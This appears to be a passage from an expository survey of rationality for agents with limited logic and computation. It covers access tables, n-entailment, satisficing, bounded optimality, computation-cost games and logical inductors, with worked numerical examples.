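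The digit is the same in every possible world, so these numbers cannot quite be probabilities that the digit is 1. Elga and Rayo treat them as probabilities that a *sentence* is true. A sentence can be true in one world and false in another because its words, even "and" and "not", can mean different things in the two worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objected that Good's accomplice changed the subject from pi to something else, and the same objection might apply here.

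Elga and Rayo consider this objection for the logician Gottlob Frege, who believed that every concept has an extension, roughly the set of things it applies to. Bertrand Russell showed in 1902 that Frege's system was contradictory. Frege was wrong about extensions, not just about words. Elga and Rayo answer that whether someone has a belief depends on their whole table. Frege had this belief because, across his table as a whole, he was disposed to do what believers do, such as assert the sentence and draw conclusions from it. Most of this behaviour involves language, but the belief need not be about language. This answer seems right about Frege but is less satisfying for a bettor, whose choice depends on a single row.

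### Watson and Moriarty's bet

Elga and Rayo can now require agents to respect obvious entailments without requiring omniscience. They call a sentence salient if the agent has it at the front of its mind. In their simplest model, an agent who understands "and", "or" and "not" must be certain, in each row, that these words work normally on the sentences salient in that situation. For any salient A and B, this implies:

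- P(not A) = 1 − P(A).
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).
- P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B).

The chain argument is no longer valid. An agent may give B at least as high a probability as A in one row, and C at least as high a probability as B in another. Because the agent can give B different probabilities in the two rows, it doesn't have to give C at least as high a probability as A in either.

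Thinking brings the rows together. When a new situation makes some logical information obvious, every row conditionalises on it. Elga and Rayo's example is a bet that one of Moriarty's associates offers Watson. It costs £5 and pays £100 if this sentence is true, where S is "it is sunny" and W is "it is windy":

((S & ¬W) ∨ S) & (¬(W & S) & ((S & W) ∨ W))

The symbols &, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not". The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson does not see this at first. In one model that Elga and Rayo describe, he treats each sentence as if a separate fair coin toss decided whether it is true, except where he sees an obvious connection between sentences. If only the whole sentence is salient, he believes it to degree ½, and the bet seems to him to be worth ½ × £100 − £5 = £45.

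Suppose he stops to think. He attends to S and ¬W, and becomes certain that "S & ¬W" is true exactly when both of them are. Then he attends to "S & ¬W" together with S, and sees that the left half of the long sentence is true exactly when S is. In the right half, he works out that "(S & W) ∨ W" is true exactly when W is, and that "¬(W & S)" rules out W and S both being true. The left half therefore requires sun and the right half requires wind without sun, so he now gives the sentence a probability of 0 in every row of his table and declines the bet.

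The choice rule also applies to deciding whether to think. Suppose Watson is sure that he can work out the answer. Before he starts, he expects to win £95 if the sentence is true and to keep his money if it is false, so the expected value is ½ × £95 = £47.50. Thinking is therefore worth £2.50 to him, half the £5 he would otherwise risk. This is Good's theorem again, but Elga and Rayo also apply the rule to each step of his thinking. Watson can attend to a new part of the sentence, return to an old part or dwell on a childhood memory, and he should do whichever has the highest expected utility according to his current row.

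The theorist makes these calculations, not Watson, who could hardly calculate the value of attending to part of the sentence without attending to it. Elga and Rayo acknowledge the regress of deciding how to decide, but leave it for further work. Their theory also inherits a weakness from Hacking's, since Watson would have no reason to think if he were groundlessly confident in the sentence.

### Too many rows, and too much logic

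Critics of the view that minds are divided have worried that an access table could become just a list of dispositions. If the table had a separate row for every choice an agent ever makes, one could describe almost any behaviour as maximising expected utility. The table for the digit is already close to this, since it has one row for each question.

Elga and Rayo reply that the rows should be fine enough to capture the agent's rational dispositions and coarse enough to describe them systematically, and that different purposes may call for different tables. This advice is reasonable for explaining behaviour but less helpful for judging whether an agent chose rationally, because the verdict can depend on how finely the theorist divides the rows.

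Another objection, from Dogramaci, is that even the local requirement is too strict. Suppose a poker player is about to receive a card from a shuffled deck and has in mind the propositions that it is an ace and that it is a heart. The player correctly believes to degree 4/52 that it is an ace, 13/52 that it is a heart, and 1/52 that it is both. Under the requirement, the player must then believe to degree exactly 16/52 that it is an ace or a heart, but we would not normally call a player irrational for being slightly off. Elga and Rayo accept this and say that in a realistic theory, what counts as obvious would depend on the agent's abilities, though they expect the details to be too messy for a concise mathematical account.

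The rule for learning seems to cause a more serious problem with long sentences. Watson needed only a few steps because attending to each connective once is enough for any contradiction of this kind, however long. After he has attended to each "and", "or" and "not" together with the parts it joins, every row gives probability 1 to their all working normally, and a coherent probability function must then give the contradiction probability 0. A sentence with a thousand letters and five thousand connectives would take about five thousand steps, but nobody knows a method that settles all such sentences in a number of steps proportional to their length. Checking how each connective works is easy. The hard part is combining the results, which the model does without any further steps. Elga and Rayo call it a toy model and suggest that not every row should be updated on every new piece of information,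 but the difficulty would remain, since even a single row updated on all of it would represent too much logical ability.

### Constraining how beliefs change

In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring accept the chain argument but keep a single set of degrees of belief. They describe how an agent's beliefs can change when it reasons, depending on how many steps it can manage, and place no logical requirements on what it believes at any one time.

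A sentence *n-entails* another if one can derive the second from the first in at most n applications of some chosen rules. If the only rule is to infer A from "A and B", then "A and B" 1-entails A, while "(A and B) and (A and B)" 2-entails A but does not 1-entail it. Since two one-step entailments may combine into a two-step entailment, an agent who can take only one step may be unable to reach everything that follows by a chain of single steps.

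The agent spreads its probability over worlds, some of which are impossible. An impossible world is a set of sentences that may be incomplete or contradictory. When the agent reasons, it adds to each impossible world some sentences that follow from it within n steps, and leaves that world's probability unchanged. For example, an agent might give probability 0.4 to a world that contains both "it rains" and "it rains or snows", 0.3 to one that contains only "it rains", and 0.3 to one that contains neither. Its degree of belief is then 0.7 in "it rains" but only 0.4 in "it rains or snows". One step of reasoning adds "it rains or snows" to the second world, which raises the agent's degree of belief in that sentence to 0.7.

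Skipper and Bjerring prove that this works in general. If A n-entails B, the agent can reason in n steps to a state in which it believes B at least as strongly as it believed A. It can also become certain of any logical truth that has a proof of n steps or fewer. This handles long sentences better than Elga and Rayo's learning rule. If the shortest proof has a million steps, an agent that can take only a thousand cannot reach the conclusion.

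Francesco Berto and Mark Jago object that the theory covers what agents *can* infer but not what they *should*, so an agent who never draws any conclusions does not violate it. Skipper and Bjerring reply that if agents are only obliged to do what they can, limits on their abilities also limit their obligations. They also share Harman's worry about cluttering the mind, and doubt that a formal theory should require particular inferences. They compare this to gathering evidence, where nobody expects formal epistemology to specify which facts are worth collecting. Elga and Rayo do offer some guidance on which inferences to draw, because their agents weigh the likely value of a thought.

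Skipper and Bjerring do not give a rule for choice, and adding one would bring back the problem with the 50-cent ticket. Suppose Watson believes Moriarty's sentence to degree ½ and then proves its negation. In their model, reasoning adds the negation to every impossible world that lacks it, but never removes a sentence from a world or discards a world. Watson ends up certain that the sentence is false while still believing to degree ½ that it is true. The bet has an expected loss of £5 on the first belief and an expected gain of £45 on the second. To get the right answer, he would also have to discard the worlds that contain both the sentence and its negation, as Pettigrew's agents do when they rule out a possibility.

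## Bounded optimality and judging the program instead of the choice

An agent with incoherent or divided beliefs may still do well if it chooses by a good procedure. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon described a house seller who may have to accept or refuse each offer before the next one arrives. The seller regards $15,000 as an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it. Simon later called this way of choosing satisficing. The acceptable price is the seller's aspiration level, which rises when good offers are easy to find and falls when they are not.

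Simon compared this seller with one who calculates the best acceptance price for each day. That price equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing today's offers and setting the best prices from tomorrow on. Suppose there is one offer a day for three days, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and the seller must take the third. A seller who refuses the second offer can expect $15,000 from the third, so that is the best acceptance price for the second day. A seller who reaches the second day can therefore expect ⅓ × $18,000 + ⅔ × $15,000 = $16,000, so on the first day the seller should accept only $18,000. This policy earns $16,667 on average. A seller who takes the first offer of at least $15,000, or whatever comes on the last day, earns $16,333 on average and doesn't need to know how likely each offer is.

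Satisficing can save a great deal of thought. Simon tried it on two chess positions, where the next sixteen moves could go in about 10²⁴ ways, and found that a player looking for a good move instead of the best one had to examine fewer than 100 of them. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) point out one reason in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. An agent can check that an option is good enough by looking at that option alone, but has to examine all the others to show that it is the best.

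It is hard to say what the aspiration level should be. If the seller could measure the cost of looking for offers in the same units as the price, there would be an optimal amount of searching. Simon thought that real agents generally don't know these costs, and that theories of limited rationality are useful for that reason.

In 1971, I. J. Good distinguished ordinary "type I" rationality from "type II" rationality, which means maximising expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs". Good's theorem covers free information, but a type II agent also has to stop thinking when further thought isn't worth the effort. Doing this perfectly leads back to the regress of deciding how to decide.

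### Four notions of rationality

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), proposed to judge the agent's program instead of its individual choices or thoughts. They distinguish four notions of rationality, which we can apply to a computer that plays chess against the clock:

- *Perfect rationality*: the computer always makes the move with the highest expected utility, given its information, as if calculation took no time.
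- *Calculative rationality*: the computer eventually finds the move that was best when it started to think. It may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.
- *Metalevel rationality*: the computer examines whichever lines of play lead it to the best choice before its time runs out. This is how Russell and Subramanian interpret type II rationality.
- *Bounded optimality*: the computer runs the program that gets the best results, on average, of all the programs it can run.

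No real computer is perfectly rational at chess, and a calculatively rational one would lose on time. Metalevel rationality counts the time spent examining lines of play, but not the time spent choosing which lines to examine, and that choice may be harder than choosing a move. Under bounded optimality, making that choice is part of the program. A program that spends too long on it will lose more games, so there is no need for a separate theory of how long it should take. This ends the regress for the agent, although someone still has to find the program.

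### The best program for a machine

Let M be a machine and L the finite set of programs it can run. When M runs a program l in an environment e, the result is a history of the world, and a utility function gives that history a value V(l, M, e). If the designer does not know which environment the agent will face, the value of the program is an average over a set E of environments, weighted by their probabilities p(e):

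V(l, M, E) = Σ p(e) · V(l, M, e).

A bounded-optimal program is any program in L for which V(l, M, E) is highest. Russell and Wefald had stated the idea informally in 1991, writing that the agent's program must be "a solution to the constrained optimization problem presented by its architecture".

Because L is finite, a best program always exists. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^(2²⁶) different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess. Bounded optimality is therefore a standard that a limited agent can fully meet, which is what Demski asked for.

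The definition does not mention degrees of belief. Russell and Subramanian are concerned first with what an agent does, "not necessarily what it thinks, or even whether it thinks at all". An agent should have degrees of belief if the best program for its machine stores probabilities and revises them by Bayes' rule, but not if the best program is a list of reflexes. The best program may even have incoherent beliefs. A program that will pay 60 cents for a ticket on either value of a binary digit is open to a Dutch book, but it loses nothing if nobody in its environment ever offers both tickets, and the memory needed to correct the prices might be more useful elsewhere.

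Ann and Bob bet alike on the rain although their beliefs differ. On this view, they would also be equally rational, provided they have the same task and act alike in everything else. The only probabilities in the definition are the weights p(e), which are the designer's.

### Sorting letters

Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and sends it to a bin. The machine must act before the next letter arrives. Each of its recognition procedures has a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward for following its answer. The machine runs some of these procedures in a fixed order. When a signal announces the next letter, the machine uses the answer from the highest-quality procedure that has finished.

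If the machine always has the same amount of time, the best program is the best procedure that finishes within it. If there is no deadline but each second lowers the value of the result by c, the best program is the procedure for which quality minus c times running time is highest. If the deadline is uncertain, it may be worth running a quick procedure first, in case the next letter comes early.

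Suppose a machine has three procedures, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the first 10 seconds. If the machine runs the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one, it has the first answer from 2 seconds on and the better answer from 7 seconds on. Its expected reward is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The 7-second procedure has the highest quality, but its expected reward when run alone is only 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the 5-second procedure alone also gives 0.25, and no program does better.

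In a simulation, Russell and Subramanian gave the sorter 40 neural networks with running times from 1 to 40. A network that ran for time t read the postcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), and the sorter could also reject a letter. The sorter did best at about 6 letters a minute. At that rate, the best sequence of networks scored about 7% more than the best single network on the same hardware. The sequence's advantage was greater when arrival times varied more.

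### Ignoring constant factors

A slightly faster machine may have a different best program, so exact results of this kind are hard to generalise. Computer scientists avoid the same problem with ordinary algorithms by ignoring constant factors. They care whether the running time of a sorting algorithm grows as n log n or n², but not whether one multiplication takes twice as long as another.

Russell and Subramanian's asymptotic bounded optimality allows similar slack. Let V\*(l, M, n, E) be the lowest value that program l obtains in any environment in E of complexity n, and let kM be a version of M that is k times faster or has k times as much memory. Then l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every program l′ and every n > n₀,

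V\*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n, E).

So once the environments are complex enough, l on the better machine must do at least as well in the worst case as any rival on the original machine. The same k has to work for every rival and every level of complexity, and the guarantee is of little use if k is enormous. There is also an average-case version. An optimal sorting algorithm in the usual sense is a special case, in which only correct answers have any value and faster ones have more.

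This slack allows a single program to cope with deadlines whose distribution the designer does not know. The designer takes good programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on units of time, and has the machine run them one after another. Russell and Subramanian show that a machine four times faster is enough to make up for the wasted work. Suppose a rival program acts at time t. The first deadline in the series at or after t is less than 2t, and all the programs up to and including the one for that deadline take less than 4t in total, because 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ʲ is less than 2 × 2ʲ. On the faster machine, they all finish before t. If the separate programs are only asymptotically optimal and need a speed-up of k, the combined program needs a speed-up of 4k.

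With the three procedures above, the program for a 1-second deadline does nothing, the programs for 2 and 4 seconds both run the 2-second procedure, and the program for 8 seconds runs the 7-second procedure. Run in sequence on the faster machine, they finish after 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.75 seconds. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the first 10 seconds, the combined program earns about 0.55. A program designed for that distribution would earn about 0.58 on the same machine, so not knowing the distribution lowers the result by only about 0.03.

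When a signal announces the deadline, the combined program stops at the signal. When an answer instead loses value at a steady rate as time passes, the designer must also give the program a quality level at which to accept an answer and stop. Russell and Subramanian call this an aspiration level, as Simon did, but here the designer calculates it.

### Games in which computation costs something

Russell and Subramanian limit what the machine can do. Another approach lets the agent run any program but lowers its utility for the computation it uses. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) apply this approach to games. Each player chooses a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer program, and the player's utility depends on both the moves and the complexity of the computation, which might be its running time, its memory use or the length of the program.

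Such a game may have no Nash equilibrium, that is, no combination of programs from which no player would gain by switching alone. Halpern and Pass show this with rock-paper-scissors. A win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, but a player also loses 1 point for using a program that always plays the same move, or 2 points for using one that randomises. If a player randomises, some fixed move does at least as well against the opponent and has a deduction 1 point smaller, so the player would gain by switching to it. Neither player can therefore randomise in an equilibrium. But if both play fixed moves, at least one of them is not winning and could win by switching moves. So there is no equilibrium, although the ordinary game has one in which both players choose each move with probability ⅓.

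An exact equilibrium can also fail to exist without any direct charge for randomising. Suppose the first 10,000 steps of computation are free and later steps are not. A program that makes at most T tosses of a fair coin can only produce probabilities that are multiples of 1/2ᵀ, and ⅓ is not one of them. But it can get very close, so the players can reach an approximate equilibrium in which neither could gain more than a tiny amount by switching. Halpern and Pass also prove that exact equilibria exist when randomising is free, under conditions such as a finite number of possible inputs.

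A single agent in a fixed environment always has a bounded-optimal program because the environment does not respond to the choice of program. If the environment contains other agents who choose their programs in response, the best program may not be well defined until we know what they will choose. Rock-paper-scissors shows that their choices need not become stable.

### Costs as explanations of behaviour

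Behaviour that looks like a mistake can be sensible once the agent's utility takes computation into account. In one of Halpern and Pass's examples, an agent must guess whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1. It can read a series of signals, but each one it reads lowers its utility. Suppose a correct guess adds 1 to its utility, each signal is right 70% of the time, and reading one subtracts 0.1. Reading one signal and following it gives an expected utility of 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Reading up to three and following the majority would raise the chance of a correct guess only to 0.784, and this gain of 0.084 is less than the utility lost by reading the extra signals. So the agent does best to read one signal and ignore the rest, though an observer might think it gives too much weight to first impressions.

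Psychologists use a similar approach called resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in a 2020 article. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes it as a restatement of an older method, rational analysis, with a penalty for using cognitive resources included in the agent's utility function. Researchers also use it in proposals for aligning AI systems with people whose cognitive abilities are limited.

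The approach was still spreading in 2025 and 2026. *More Than Irrational* (2025), from the closely related field of computational rationality, offers a model of agents with limited memory. Earlier work had mostly treated such agents only in special cases. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) looks for the bottlenecks in how people solve mathematical problems, and *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) applies resource rationality to the amount of computation language models use when answering.

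However, costs can explain too much. Halpern and Pass concede that one can explain any strategy by supposing that switching to another is costly, though they think such costs often do keep people using a strategy they know is not the best. Ortega and colleagues make the more general point that every policy is optimal for some objective. An explanation that relies on a cost therefore needs evidence for that cost beyond the behaviour it is meant to explain.

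Halpern and Pass suggest how to get such evidence in one case. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If they play a known number of rounds, standard theory predicts that they will always defect, yet people often cooperate. One simple strategy, tit for tat, cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. The best reply to it is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, but this requires counting the rounds. If the effort of counting outweighs the gain from the final defection, two players using tit for tat are in equilibrium. An experimenter could test this by showing the players how many rounds are left. If they then defected more at the end, the effort of counting would be a plausible reason for their earlier cooperation.

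### Who finds the program, and for what environment

Bounded optimality doesn't require the agent to optimise, but it seems to require the designer to do so instead. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that they leave out the effort of working out which machine is best, and assume that the players know this from experience or analysis. Russell and Subramanian admit that they are "not yet ready to announce" the best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer.

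Sometimes the design problem is manageable. For the letter sorter, there is always a best sequence that runs the networks in order of increasing quality, which leaves 2⁴⁰ candidates, about a trillion. Russell and Subramanian's algorithm finds the best of them in a number of steps proportional to 40² × 820, or about 1.3 million, where 820 is the total running time of the networks. The designer can also learn the networks from examples. If each network is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and the estimates of quality are off by at most δ, the finished program falls short of the best by at most ε + 2δ.

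No comparable method exists for richer machines, but a designer only has to solve the problem once, and the effort benefits every decision the agent will ever make. Much of the solution may come from trial and error. This is a reasonable defence of bounded optimality as a goal for engineers, but it offers little help to a person deciding how to think about a problem. There may be a best way for that person to think, but they cannot tell how far their own habits fall short of it. Demski made the same complaint about the classical ideal.

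The best program also depends on the environments the designer has in mind. With the three procedures above, a sorter that always has 8 seconds should use the 7-second procedure. If it has only 4 seconds, that procedure finishes too late, and only the 2-second one is useful. The doubling construction helps when the deadline is unknown, but not when the handwriting is unfamiliar, because it assumes that the designer knows how good each answer is. Taking the worst case instead of the average removes the need for the weights p(e), but someone still has to specify which environments are possible.

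This is a serious limitation for a theory of rationality. Two critics who assign different probabilities to the same environments may disagree about whether an agent is bounded-optimal, even if they agree about everything the agent does. To settle the disagreement, they would have to ask which probabilities are reasonable, and that is again a question about degrees of belief, this time their own. Oesterheld and colleagues instead require the agent to learn from its rewards which recommendations to follow.

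### Programs that are right by luck

Suppose an agent is asked whether a certain odd number between 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰¹ is prime. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. Fast primality tests exist, but assume the agent has no time to run one. Declining is then sensible. Yet if the number is prime, a program that just prints "prime" earns $2, and no program can do better. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) note in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* that if the agent chooses a program after the number is given, one of two programs is always optimal: the one that just prints "prime" or the one that just prints "not prime".

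One solution is for the agent to choose its program before it knows the number. If all odd numbers in this range are equally likely, the best program on average is one that declines. About one in 35 of these numbers is prime, so a program that always answers "composite" would lose about $27 on average. Storing the right answers for some of the numbers would hardly ever help, because there are more than 10²⁹ of them and a computer with 8 megabytes of memory has room for only 67 million bits.

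This works well for an agent that faces many similar questions, but somebody has to choose the questions. In the earlier choice between a payoff equal to the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of pi and a sure 0.6, the best program depends on that choice of questions. If we judge programs by how they do on a wide range of remote digits, the best one presumably takes the 0.6. If we judge them by the first million digits, an 8-megabyte computer can store every answer, and the best program takes the digit whenever it is 1. If we judge them by this one digit, the best program takes the digit if it is 1, even if the program does no calculation. Savage asked about a single bet, and the definition of bounded optimality doesn't specify which set of questions that bet belongs to.

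The other solution is to represent the agent's uncertainty about the program. In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, Halpern and Pass (2011) let a program's running time and the correctness of its answer depend on an unknown state of the world. Some of these states are impossible, such as one in which a composite number is prime. The agent runs the program with the highest expected utility according to the agent's own probabilities. With the stakes above, it should trust a quick primality test only if it is at least 99.9% sure the test is right.

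This gives the sensible answer for a single number or a single digit of pi, and a lucky guess no longer counts as rational just because it is correct. But it makes the agent's choice depend on its degrees of belief about mathematics, which bounded optimality was supposed to do without. So, as on Hacking's theory, we cannot criticise groundless certainty about the digit unless we have some standard for beliefs about questions the agent cannot yet answer.

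## Logical induction and beliefs that no efficient trader can exploit

Hacking's theory lets an agent be unsure of a remote digit of pi, but it also lets the agent be almost certain of one for no reason. Garrabrant and colleagues find a similar gap in other ways of relaxing coherence, which enforce a logical constraint only once someone has proved it and leave open what the agent should believe until then. Their logical induction criterion applies to the whole series of an agent's beliefs over time, and limits how much efficient betting strategies can win by betting against those beliefs.

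### Prices, proofs and traders

The agent revises its beliefs once a day. On day n it posts a price Pₙ(A), between 0 and 1, for each sentence A of a formal language, such as that of arithmetic. This price is its degree of belief in A, and anyone may buy or sell dollar tickets on A at that price. A *market* is a computable sequence of such price lists, P₁, P₂, P₃, …

A *deductive process* produces theorems as a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, each containing the one before. For example, Dₙ might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. One can also picture the process as a database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs.

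A *trader* is a program that outputs an order each day for how many tickets to buy or sell on each sentence, depending on the prices up to and including that day's. It is efficiently computable if it produces the order for day n in time polynomial in n. The order must vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale.

Some tickets take a very long time to settle, and others never do, so we need a way to value a trader's holdings without waiting for them to settle. A *plausible world* on day n is an assignment of truth values to all sentences that makes everything in Dₙ true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. In each plausible world, a trader's holdings are worth its cash, plus a dollar for each ticket it has bought on a sentence that is true in that world, minus a dollar for each such ticket it has sold.

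Suppose a trader buys four tickets on "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents each and sells one ticket on Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents, for a net cost of $2.62. If Dₙ contains "1 + 1 = 2" but does not settle the conjecture, the holdings, net of this cost, are worth $0.38 in plausible worlds where the conjecture is true and $1.38 where it is false. If Dₙ settles neither sentence, the worst plausible value is −$3.62.

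A trader *exploits* the market if the set of all these values, on every day and in every world plausible on that day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. The trader never stands to lose more than some fixed amount, but there is no limit to what it may have gained. The criterion is then:

*A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.*

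A logical inductor, as Garrabrant and colleagues define it, is a market that no efficient trader can exploit. A market that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day is not a logical inductor, because a trader can exploit it by buying one ticket a day. If the theorem is proved on day 10, the worst plausible value of the trader's holdings is −$4.50, on day 9. From day 10 on, the holdings gain 50 cents a day in every plausible world.

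The lower bound matters because some gamblers can profit at fair prices if their losses are unlimited. A gambler who bets on binary digits at even odds and doubles the stake after every loss makes a net profit each time a losing run ends. But the losses during a run can grow without limit, so this strategy does not exploit the market.

A trader can also profit from tickets that never pay. Suppose the deductive process proves "A or B" but can never prove either one alone. If A costs 20 cents and B costs 30 cents, ten tickets on each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. Similarly, a market that keeps pricing each possible value of remote binary digits at 60 cents loses to a trader who sells both tickets each day, even if the trader knows none of the digits.

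### How to find prices that no trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process, and they give an algorithm that computes one.

The algorithm first needs a list of all the efficiently computable traders. No general test can identify the programs that run in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial, and stops each program after the number of steps its polynomial allows. A program that has not produced a valid order by then trades nothing that day. This list includes every efficiently computable trader. The k-th trader joins the market on day k, so the algorithm handles only finitely many traders on any day.

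Next, the algorithm gives each trader a budget. If a trader with a budget of $10 has holdings worth −$6 in some plausible world, it has $4 left in that world. If its next order could lose $8 there, the algorithm halves the order. Too small a budget might stop a good trader from profiting, so the algorithm runs a separate copy of each trader for every whole-number budget.

It then pools all the copies, multiplying the orders of trader k with budget b by 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. The pool can never lose more than the sum of b/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ over all k and b, which is $2. If any trader on the list exploits the market, so does some copy of it with a large enough budget. The pool contains a fixed fraction of that copy's trades, and the other copies together can lose at most $2, so the pool also exploits the market.

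We still need to find prices at which the pool cannot gain. Suppose there is only one sentence and two traders. At a price of x dollars, one trader buys 3 × (0.7 − x) tickets and the other buys 0.3 − x, where a negative number means a sale. Together they buy 2.4 − 4x tickets, which is zero at a price of 60 cents. The first trader then buys 0.3 of a ticket and the second sells 0.3 of a ticket, so whatever one gains the other loses. The market learns because a trader who keeps losing uses up its budget and stops affecting the price.

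With many sentences, the price of one may affect the orders for another. Suppose a rule raises each price by the number of tickets the pool would buy, or lowers it by the number the pool would sell, but keeps every price between 0 and 1. Since orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the pool buys a ticket only if it costs $1 and sells one only if its price is $0, so neither trade can make a profit in any world.

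The algorithm searches for rational-number prices close enough to these that the pool can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n. Over all days, that adds up to at most a dollar. The pool therefore does not exploit the market, and so neither does any trader on the list.

The continuity requirement also prevents traders from exploiting sentences about the market itself. For example, a sentence can be true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. A trader who could buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price would profit at every price. But if a trader's orders vary continuously with the price, there must be a price between buying and selling at which the trader does neither. For a sequence of such sentences, one for each day, a logical inductor's prices tend to 50 cents.

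### Why a remote digit gets the right odds

Let Aₙ be the claim that the decimal digit of pi at position Ack(n) is a 7, where Ack is the Ackermann function. This function grows so fast that the digits are soon too far along to compute, although the claims themselves are short. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of claims *pseudorandom* with frequency p if the proportion of true ones tends to p, both overall and in every infinite subsequence that an efficient rule can pick out. The rule may use the market's prices. They assume without proof that the claims Aₙ are pseudorandom with frequency 1/10. If so, any logical inductor's price for Aₙ on day n tends to 10 cents.

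Suppose instead that this price fell below 6 cents on infinitely many days. A trader could buy a ticket on one of those days, wait for the deductive process to settle it, and then look for another cheap ticket. This is an efficient rule for picking claims, so about a tenth of the tickets must pay in the long run. Every hundred tickets cost less than $6 and pay about $10, so the profits grow without limit.

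The possible losses have a limit. The trader may have bad luck at first, but the proportion of winning tickets tends to a tenth, so its losses on settled tickets can never exceed some fixed amount. It also never holds more than one unsettled ticket. It therefore exploits the market, which contradicts the criterion. If the price were too high infinitely often, the trader would sell tickets instead, and the same argument works for any gap from 10 cents, however small. (To keep its orders continuous, the trader has to buy a fraction of a ticket when the price is just above 6 cents. The full proof allows for this.)

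For binary digits, the corresponding price is 50 cents. This is the degree of belief that seemed sensible at the start, even though the classical axioms forbid it. An agent that is 98% sure of such digits for no reason can stay that way for any finite number of days, but not forever. This partly answers the complaint that Hacking's theory allows groundless confidence, though only for an agent that faces an endless series of similar questions.

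In a harder case, claims come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and one remote digit per group decides whether its claims are all true or all false. A good reasoner should still believe each claim to degree ½ before learning the digit. But if the fourth group is true, at least 1,000 of the first 1,111 claims are true, and the reasoner looks badly calibrated. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger theorem that covers such cases by requiring the right frequency only in subsequences sparse enough for the earlier answers to come in before the next claim.

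The same example shows why the calibration result needs careful wording. If a logical inductor gives claims a probability of about 0.8 on infinitely many days, and the proportion of truths among those claims converges, it converges to about 0.8. If the proportion doesn't converge, it still comes close to 0.8 infinitely often. Calibration alone would be a weak requirement, because a reasoner could improve its average by calling some claims it is certain are true "80% likely". The inductor also meets a stronger requirement, that no efficient rule can pick out a subsequence of claims on which its prices are too high or too low on average, provided the frequency of truth in that subsequence converges.

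### What else follows from the criterion

In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve properties that people have wanted from a reasoner who is uncertain about logic. They built only two of these into the design of logical inductors, computability and resistance to exploitation by efficient traders, and showed that the other ten follow. Most of the proofs describe a trader who would get rich if the inductor lacked the property.

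For example, the price of each sentence must converge. If the price of some sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could repeatedly buy at the low price and sell at the high one, making more than 20 cents each time. The limiting prices are also coherent. The price of every theorem converges to a dollar and that of every refutable sentence to zero, so the agent approaches logical omniscience about the theory behind the deductive process.

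The prices of sentences that the theory can neither prove nor refute settle strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of such a sentence sank towards 0, a trader with one dollar could buy a ticket at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than the dollar, but in some plausible world all its tickets would pay. So if no run of a million sevens occurs in pi, and the theory cannot prove this, the agent's degree of belief that there is no such run will settle below 1, though it may be very close. The agent will also learn not to expect a search to find a run within any computable time limit.

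A logical inductor also learns patterns before anyone proves their instances. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. For each n, one can prove that the n-th output is 0, 1 or 2 by running the program, but this may take far more than n days. The inductor's price for that claim on day n still tends to a dollar as n grows. Otherwise, a trader could profit by repeatedly buying such claims for less than a dollar and waiting for the proofs. The inductor may be unable to tell which of the three outputs is correct, but its prices for them will eventually add up to about a dollar.

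Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. A theory in which an agent changes its beliefs only when it proves something leaves out this kind of evidence.

Finally, a logical inductor learns to trust its later beliefs. Its degree of belief in a claim today is close to what it expects that degree to be on a given later day. Trust requires more than this, because an agent that believes a claim to degree ½ might expect to become certain of it if it is false and certain of its negation if it is true. That agent expects no change on average, but it would be foolish to defer to its future self. The inductor also meets a stronger condition. Roughly, if it supposes that it will later believe a claim to degree at least p, then on that supposition it now believes the claim to degree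 at least p. The precise version blurs the later degree of belief slightly, to allow for claims such as "my later degree of belief in this sentence will be below ½".

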